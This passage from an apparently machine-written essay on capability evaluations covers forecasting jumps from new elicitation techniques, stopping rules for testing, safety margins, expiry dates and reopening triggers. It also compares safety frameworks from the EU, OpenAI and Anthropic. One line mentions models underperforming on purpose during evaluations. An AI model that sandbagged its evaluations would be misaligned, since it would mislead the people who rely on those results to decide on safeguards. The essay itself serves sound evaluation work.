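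The outcomes are also uneven, which an average of 22 does not show. To allow for uncertainty about the rate, the evaluator can average over all possible rates, as Pesaran and colleagues average over p. If there were three jumps in four years, a common neutral prior gives a chance of (4/5)^3, or 51%, that the next year has none.

| Jumps in the next year | Probability | Tasks still to come, including 2 from the old curve |
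|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 2 |
| 1 | 31% | 32 |
| 2 | 12% | 62 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 92 or more |

The chances are about even between finding almost no more tasks and finding at least thirty. Reporting "about 24 more tasks" would be misleading, since no row of the table is close to 24.

Counting smaller improvements as jumps would raise the rate but lower the average size. The expected number of tasks would barely change, because the rate times the average size is the total past gain divided by the number of years. But one large jump can account for most of that total. If the three past jumps had added 10, 20 and 60 tasks, the forecast would still be 22.5, but it would drop to 7.5 without the largest jump.

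The evaluator also has to decide which past techniques resemble the ones that could come next. Chain-of-thought prompting and agent scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged, while reasoning training changes them. If the evaluator is estimating what users could do with a model that they can reach only through a company's servers and cannot train, reasoning training belongs in a different sample. Removing it leaves two of the three jumps and lowers the chance of a jump next year from 53% to 39%. If the developer has published the weights, outsiders can train the model too, and all three jumps may count.

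### A forecast from published techniques

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, attempted a forecast of this kind with real techniques. As part of a risk-assessment project at SaferAI, a safety organisation, they wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. Evaluators have the same question about a fixed system.

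They listed 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, in five categories: prompting, tools, scaffolds, training data, and ways of choosing among several answers. They guessed each technique's compute-equivalent gain on an "average task", mostly by adjusting figures from Davidson and colleagues. They chose about 3 for chain-of-thought prompting, a compromise between more than 9 in the original results and about 1.5 on several tasks in a later study with better-trained models.

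Gains from different techniques overlap, so multiplying them all would give too much. Lifland and colleagues first estimated a total for each category, then sorted the five totals from the largest, C0, to the smallest, C4, and combined them as

C0 · C1^M · C2^(M²) · C3^(M³) · C4^(M⁴).

M runs from 0, where only the best category counts, to 1, where the gains multiply fully. They chose 0.6. At that value, the category totals for October 2023 (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16) give a combined gain of about 45,000. The same totals give about 1,200 when M is 0.3 and about 2.4 million when M is 0.8.

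The trend over time depends on M in the same way. The combined gain grew about fourfold a year with M at 0.3, tenfold at 0.6 and fortyfold at 0.8. There was little evidence to support the choice of M. Lifland and colleagues had expected a tree-searching agent, LATS, to make the earlier ReAct scaffold redundant, but on one question-answering test the two gains multiplied almost fully. They say that this is a single data point and that there was surprisingly little published research on how techniques combine.

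The number of jumps in their list also depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Six of the techniques raised the total for their category at least fivefold, and counting each of those as a jump gives nearly two a year. Chain-of-thought prompting is not one of the six, because it raised the prompting total only from 26 to 45, but an evaluator who measured jumps by GSM8K scores would rank it near the top.

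Lifland and colleagues describe much of their work as guesswork and mainly conclude that the data are insufficient. They recommend running combinations of techniques on fixed models and forecasting the scores directly. An evaluator could do this with published techniques and the forty-task system's own suite, and would not have to convert compute into tasks. The trend cannot continue indefinitely for a fixed model. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be practically impossible to find a technique that made GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

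### Where the upper edge moved

The study by Zhang and colleagues, which fitted a ceiling to one generation of models and tested it on the next, offers a way to check such forecasts against what happened. Their curve relates the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed to z, the logarithm of training compute:

q(z) = y0 + L/(1 + e^(−(α + βz))),

where y0 is the lowest score, L the height of the rise, and α and β set its position and steepness. To make the curve follow the upper edge and not the middle of the data, the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

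The edge stayed stable on BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps. It moved on hard competition maths and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The predictions missed most clearly in the first test, where Zhang and colleagues used models from June 2024 or earlier to predict the following three months.

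Maths and instruction following were also the two areas where post-training improved base models most. On MMLU-Pro, base models were close to the edge even before post-training. This suggests that an evaluator should estimate the rate of jumps separately for each kind of task, and expect more jumps where post-training already makes a large difference.

The curve was only moderately better than a ceiling that was the same at every level of compute. Its average error in the share of models below the edge was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the constant ceiling. But when Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 newer models from outside the original leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026, the earlier edge still bounded the best scores on nearly every task except maths.

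The main tests behind this result looked only about three months ahead and covered nine months in total, which is much too short to estimate how many jumps happen in a year. All the models also went through the same evaluation procedure, so no new scaffold could have moved the edge. The result therefore gives an evaluator little reason to lower the estimated rate of jumps for everything except maths.

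A ceiling at the top 2% can also miss the first sign of a jump. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of a model with about a billion weights scored 48% on the maths test, while the next-best version scored 8%. They suspect that isolated results like this come from leaked test questions or narrow tuning, since several teams usually reproduce a technique that works broadly. Discounting such results makes sense for a ceiling that should be reliably attainable, but an evaluator looking for jumps should investigate them, because the first team to use a real new technique would also have an isolated result for a while.

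### Borrowing from other software projects

Software engineers have long borrowed from earlier projects when a new one has too few known faults to fit a curve. The simplest approach is to take the detection rate b from a similar project and estimate only the total number of faults from the new data. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, instead trained a neural network on many artificial discovery curves, because companies seldom publish their fault records. They generated curves from four standard reliability growth models, including Goel–Okumoto, and used those that most resembled the new project's curve.

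They tested the network on 60 real records, using the first half of each to predict the second. Its median error was 13.7% to 23.3% lower than the best-fitting traditional model's, depending on the error measure. It did clearly better on 38 records and clearly worse on 21. The network, which learned from artificial curves, also outperformed a version that learned from 59 real projects.

None of the four models has a change-point, so the network learned from artificial curves that all level off smoothly. An evaluator could use such a network to estimate how many more tasks the current methods will find, especially early in a campaign, but it would give no useful probability for a jump. Adding artificial curves with jumps would not solve this, because whoever generates them would have to choose how often jumps occur and how large they are, and the network would learn those choices.

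Real records of jumps in software testing would not help much, even if there were more of them. Those jumps come from new code, extra testers and automated tools, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often someone invents a way to get more out of a language model. The method of Pesaran and colleagues needs past breaks that resemble the next one, so the most useful records would be logs of earlier elicitation campaigns, with the date of each new technique and the additional tasks the model could do with it.

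### Objections to putting a number on it

With so few jumps, the interval for the rate would stay wide for a long time. If jumps continued at 0.75 a year, sixteen years of records would contain about twelve, and the 90% interval would still run from about 0.4 to 1.2. Counting jumps on many benchmarks gives a larger sample, but the extra jumps add less information than they would if they were independent. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on dozens of benchmarks at about the same time, and that is closer to one event than to dozens.

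The estimated rate also depends on when the record starts. People tend to start counting from a memorable breakthrough, which guarantees at least one jump in the sample. If no jumps had occurred in the two years before the evaluator's four-year record, including those years would lower the rate from 0.75 to 0.5 jumps per year.

Researchers rarely publish techniques that failed, and they soon forget them. The missing failures inflate estimates of what a newly announced technique will add to a particular system, but they don't bias a count of successful jumps per year, which excludes failures anyway. That count is still too low, because companies can keep their best methods private.

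There is no agreed way to measure the size of a jump. Possible measures include the number of tasks added, the gain in score and the equivalent multiple of training compute, and these can rank the same techniques differently. For a particular evaluation, the most useful measure is the number of tasks added on the evaluator's own suite, but past techniques must first be run on that suite. The evaluator could add the old techniques to the present system one at a time, in order of publication, and record which tasks each makes solvable. This would give measured jump sizes for the calculation, although newer models may already have learned to do some of what the old techniques did.

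A past rate may also not hold if AI systems do more of the research. If that doubled the rate of new elicitation techniques, the chance of a jump within a year would rise from 53% to 78%. But faster progress overall might not mean more jumps for an existing model, because developers may put the extra research into new models, or build good techniques into training, leaving outsiders less to discover.

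Information about what causes jumps might do better than any average rate. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break:

1. The break is predictable in principle.
2. Information that would help to predict it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information in time.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to choose the right model.
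6. The resulting forecast is accurate enough to be useful, with a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

They separate the ordinary causes of a series from the causes of its breaks, which may be political, legal or technological. For instance, prices, incomes and interest rates normally explain how much money people in Britain hold, but the break in the 1980s came from a law that allowed interest on current accounts. They also give the example of Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in 1769. A Maori watching from the shore the day before could not have predicted it, but an observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have.

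A discovery curve gives the evaluator only an outsider's view. OpenAI's staff were much better placed to foresee the jump from reasoning training because they saw the scores rise before the release, whereas outsiders failed the third condition. An evaluator may therefore learn more about the next jump by asking developers what they are testing than by refining the rate of past jumps. Castle and colleagues admit that they have no clear case of anyone forecasting an economic break before it happened, and they think such forecasts will remain likely to fail.

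These objections are good reasons to distrust any particular rate, but leaving jumps out of the forecast sets the rate to zero. The curve's prediction of 2 more tasks within a year does this when it is read as a forecast for the system. Even 0.2 jumps a year, the low end of the interval, adds 6 expected tasks, three times as many as the curve predicts.

For jumps to add no more tasks on average than the 2 the curve predicts, they would have to come at a rate of at most 2/30 a year, or one every fifteen years. At that rate, the chance of seeing three or more in four years is less than 0.3%. An evaluator who ignores jumps therefore needs a reason to discount the past ones, such as evidence that the model cannot do the remaining tasks however people use it.

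The evaluator can report the chance of a jump, as a range, next to the forecast for present methods. The evaluator should also list the past jumps used to estimate it, so that readers who would count them differently can redo the calculation.

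## Deciding when to stop if a jump may come later

Testing can end far too soon if testers use the stopping formula in the obvious way, refitting the curve at regular intervals and stopping the first time the formula gives a date that has already passed. This happened in the one careful replay of the rule on real data.

### Waiting for the signal to settle

Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed a finished record of 397 software faults as if testing were still under way. They assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 afterwards, and that each unit of testing time cost $20. They first fitted the curve after 8,500 time units and refitted it every 500. With hindsight, the cheapest time to stop was at 79,397 time units, for a total cost of $1.92 million.

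| When testing stops | Time | Cost relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| At the first signal to stop | 30,500 | 1.208 |
| 20 refits later | 40,500 | about 1.05 |
| After 42 signals in a row | 51,000 | 1.003 |
| At the date from a fit to the whole record | 60,069 | 1.039 |

Under these assumptions, finding a fault before release saves $14,900, which pays for 745 units of testing. The drop in cost between 30,500 and 51,000 units of testing implies that testers found about 54 more faults in that time, or one every 380 units. Testing was still saving about twice what it cost when the first signal came.

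The estimates of a and b shift with every quiet or busy spell. A few quiet weeks make the curve look flatter than it is, so a team that checks often is likely to get its first signal to stop during a lull. Waiting for the signal to repeat filters out many of these false alarms. A running chart of the estimated time still needed, like the one Dalal and McIntosh gave to testers, would also show whether the estimate has settled.

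Nagaraju and Fiondella found the number 42 by looking back over one record with one model, so it has no special significance. Luck also played a part, since stopping there did even better than stopping at the date estimated from all the data. The cost was also nearly flat by then, and between 51,000 and 79,397 further testing saved barely more than it cost.

For the evaluator with forty tasks, it is better to stop somewhat late than somewhat early if the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The best day to stop is day 60. Stopping 30 days earlier would save 30 days of testing but leave about seven tasks unfound, each worth ten days, for a net loss equivalent to 40 days of testing. Stopping 30 days later would waste only about 14 days, because the extra month would still find one or two tasks.

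Waiting works because each new week of data comes from the same process and improves the estimates of a and b. It doesn't help with a jump that comes from outside the campaign, because none of the 42 refits would include data on a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. The team would benefit only if the scaffold arrived during the wait. At 0.75 jumps a year, the made-up rate used earlier for this evaluator, the chance of that in two weeks is about 3%.

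### Paying for a new tool midway

A team can also bring about a change of method itself. Huang and Lyu worked out when a software project should buy or build a new testing tool partway through. Their model adds two things to the usual cost of testing and repairs: the cost of the tool, c0, and the extra fraction of faults, P, that it finds before release. Each extra fault costs c1 to fix instead of the larger c2, so the tool pays for itself if

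P · m(t) · (c2 − c1) > c0.

In their example, a fault costs 10 to fix during testing and 50 afterwards, and a unit of testing effort costs 100. The tool arrives in week 19 and costs 1,000 plus 10 for each further unit of effort. They used the fault record of the large database program, in which testers eventually found 358 faults.

| | Total cost | Best release time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 4,720 | Week 24.28 |
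| With a tool that finds 10% more faults | 4,131 | Week 24.28 |

The tool cuts the total cost by 12% without delaying the release. If it finds at most 6% more faults, the project is better off without it. This limit follows roughly from the tool's basic cost of 1,000 alone. Each extra fault found saves 40, so the tool has to find 25 more faults to recover that cost, and 25 is about 7% of 358.

Huang and Lyu assume that the manager knows P in advance, but P is the hardest thing for an evaluator to know about a new scaffold. If the scaffold already exists, a short trial on some of the unsolved tasks will give a rough estimate of it.

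A tool that only speeds up the work finds extra faults that users would otherwise have run into, so P cannot exceed the share still to be found from the old total. On day 60, 2 tasks remain on top of the 38 already found, so P is at most about 5%. Such a tool is then worth at most 20 days of testing, however good it is. A scaffold that opens 30 new tasks corresponds to a P of 79% and needs a separate calculation.

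### Whether to search for a better method

After day 60, the evaluator can expect the present methods to solve fewer than 0.1 new tasks a day. Inventing a better scaffold next month would not change that rate, so a likely jump is no reason to keep using them. If anything, it makes the extra days less useful, because the new scaffold would probably solve the last two tasks as well.

Days spent looking for a new method are a different investment. Suppose that a search takes 20 days and that, if it succeeds, 30 more tasks become reachable at the old detection rate of 0.05 a day. As with the total shift on day 60, the stopping rule then calls for another 55 days of testing, in which the evaluator can expect to solve 30 tasks. At ten days' worth each, the net gain from a successful search is

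30 × 10 − 55 = 245 days.

The search costs 20 days whether it succeeds or not. With p for the chance of success, it pays if

p × 245 > 20, so p > 8%.

| What a successful search brings | Further days of testing | Net gain in days | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 new tasks | 36 | 64 | 31% |
| 30 new tasks | 55 | 245 | 8% |
| 30 new tasks and a fourfold detection rate | 21 | 294 | 7% |
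| 60 new tasks | 69 | 531 | 4% |

The number of tasks a new method would open matters far more than how fast it finds them, and how bad it is to miss a task matters even more. If missing a task were as bad as losing 100 days of testing instead of ten, a search for 30 tasks would be worth making even with less than a 1% chance of success.

A single team starting from scratch should not assume it has an 8% chance of finding a jump in 20 days, because at 0.75 jumps a year the whole field has only about a 4% chance of producing one in that time. The team has much better odds with published scaffolds and prompts that nobody has yet tried on this system, so any search should start with these.

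After a failed search, the team should lower its estimate of the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose the team gives a 20% chance that a better method is within its reach, and a 50% chance that 20 days of work would find the method if it is. The search then has a 10% chance of success and is worth making. If it fails, the chance that a better method is within reach falls to 11%, and a second search like the first would have only about a 6% chance of success. The team should then stop unless it has a new idea.

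The calculation also assumes that every missed task does its full damage, which is true only if outsiders eventually find the method. If outsiders have only an even chance of finding it while the system is in use, each new task is worth about five days instead of ten, and the search needs a nearly 20% chance of success. Ten days is the safer assumption for a model with openly published weights, because outsiders can study it for years.

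A likely jump justifies staying on only if the evaluators will lose access to the system when they stop, because they would then have to be there when the jump arrives to gain from it. A jump is worth 245 days to them, and at 0.75 jumps a year the daily chance of one is 0.2%, so a day of waiting brings in about half a day's value. Added to the last finds from the old methods, that would justify roughly two more weeks. At 1.9 jumps a year, the top of the earlier interval, each day of waiting would bring in more than a day's value, so waiting would remain worthwhile indefinitely. Arranging lasting access to the system would take far fewer resources than waiting.

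### Margins, expiry dates and triggers

Once testing stops, the remaining protection comes from how people use the result. A safety margin means acting as if the system could do more than anyone has shown. An expiry date limits how long the result counts, and triggers are events that reopen testing before then.

Suppose a company has to add safeguards once a system can solve 75 tasks in the suite. The evaluator's system has solved 38 and is expected to solve 2 more, so it looks far below that threshold. A jump of 30 tasks would take it to about 70, and the company's decision would still be safe. A second jump of that size would take it to about 100, which is over the threshold.

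The chance of a second jump depends on how long the company relies on the result. With three jumps in the past four years, averaging over the possible rates as before gives a chance of (4/(4 + h))³ that no jump occurs in the next h years. The chance of exactly one jump is 3h/(4 + h) times that.

| Result relied on for | Chance of at least one jump | Of two or more | Of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
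| 3 months | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 49% | 18% | 6% |

A wider margin therefore allows a later expiry date. If the company accepts a 10% chance that the result fails before it expires, a result with no margin lasts about seven weeks, and one with room for a single jump lasts about eight months. These figures assume that every jump is 30 tasks, and a single jump of 60 would exceed a margin built for 30. They also rest on three invented events, so a real evaluator should recalculate them with a range of rates and sizes.

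Triggers can catch some jumps sooner. Three kinds of event are worth watching for:

- The developer changes the weights, adds tools, or lets the system think or run for longer.
- Someone publishes a prompt or scaffold that clearly improves a comparable system.
- Anyone solves a task on the unsolved list with this system.

The evaluator can reopen testing without committing to another 60 days by first trying the new method on the unsolved tasks for five days. If at least three are solved, which is the alarm level worked out earlier for a late jump, the evaluator can restart the full campaign. This requires the team to keep its access to the system, its test set-up and its list of unsolved tasks.

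### What safety frameworks require in late 2026

The most detailed public rules are in the safety and security chapter (10 July 2025) of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign the code must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and "under-elicitation of model evaluations". It should be appropriate for the risk, but the code does not specify a size.

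The code requires companies to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools the companies expect in normal use. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In the forty-task example, evaluators would find only 25 of the 40 reachable tasks in 20 days of work, although a large company could fit much more effort into each day.

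The code's triggers closely match the main sources of jumps. A company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail, and update its report to the EU's AI Office if one of them occurs. It must also update the report if the model's abilities change materially, for example through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must update the reports on its most capable models every six months even if none of these triggers occurs.

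Models whose capabilities have not changed are exempt from the six-month update. A company might claim this exemption for a model whose weights and tools are unchanged, even if outsiders have since learned to get much more out of it. Other parts of the code count against that reading. Any development suggesting that the assessment is "materially inaccurate" is also a ground for an update, and the code's examples of monitoring include watching software repositories and public forums. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

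The companies' own frameworks are looser on this point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. The company also records the conditions under which its case for safety may no longer hold.

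OpenAI (2026) published that framework on 28 May and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, combines quick automated evaluations with occasional deeper ones. It lets evaluators replace the measured score with "a conservative upper bound" if a model may be underperforming on purpose. These terms may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for structured safety arguments as still in progress.

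OpenAI's Astra model shows why a first assessment should stay open to revision. The company initially judged that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model did reach that level, which meant stronger safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, schedules risk reports mainly by the calendar. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A better scaffold for a model already on the market doesn't trigger a separate analysis, so the resulting gain could go unassessed until the next regular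 report. At 0.75 jumps a year, the chance of at least one between reports is 17% to 30%.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, dealt with such gains more directly. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the policy required new evaluations every three months to monitor "fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". The October 2024 version changed this to "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also included a qualitative margin, allowing the company to deploy a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

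In a comment below *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team relied on that margin. The team member wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. This argument is reasonable while the distance is large, but as models approach a threshold, it needs an estimate of how much capability better elicitation could add.

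### Writing down the decision

A stopping decision is easier to check, and harder to misuse, if the evaluator writes its conditions next to the result. Here is an invented statement for the forty-task system, after a 20-day search that found nothing better:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | The system solved 38 of 200 tasks at least once |
| Methods tried | Six prompts, two scaffolds with a command line and web access, and the best of 20 answers; no fine-tuning |
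| Effort | 60 days with these methods, including at least 200 attempts at each unsolved task, with up to 50 turns and 64,000 tokens per attempt |
| Search for better methods | 20 days on three published scaffolds and one of our own, with no new tasks solved |
| Estimated remainder with these methods | About 2 tasks, or 4 if the detection rate is 0.04 a day instead of 0.05 |
| Reason for stopping | Another day would find less than 0.1 task, and another search has about a 6% chance of success, below the 8% needed |
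| Margin | Treat the system as able to solve 70 tasks, which allows for one jump of 30 |
| Expiry | Six months from today, with about a 6% chance of two or more jumps before then, based on three past jumps |
| Reopen sooner if | The weights, tools or run limits change; a new method clearly improves a comparable system; or anyone solves a task on the unsolved list |

The remainder and the margin measure different things, though readers will be tempted to merge them. Quoting the remainder without the words "with these methods" overstates what it covers. The 70 is a precaution rather than a forecast, and the evaluator thinks a jump probably won't come within the six months.

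Another warning sign is that people apply a result to a system nobody tested. A product team may cite the statement for a version with longer runs or a new tool, even though testing should have resumed after either change.

Readers may also mistake the 6% for a measured failure rate. If a decision would change at 15%, the evaluator should show how the figure changes with the count of past jumps.

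When the six months are up, the absence of a jump is by itself weak support for renewing the statement, because it lowers the estimated rate of jumps only from 0.75 to 0.67 a year. Before renewing it, the evaluator should try the elicitation methods that have come out since the last test.
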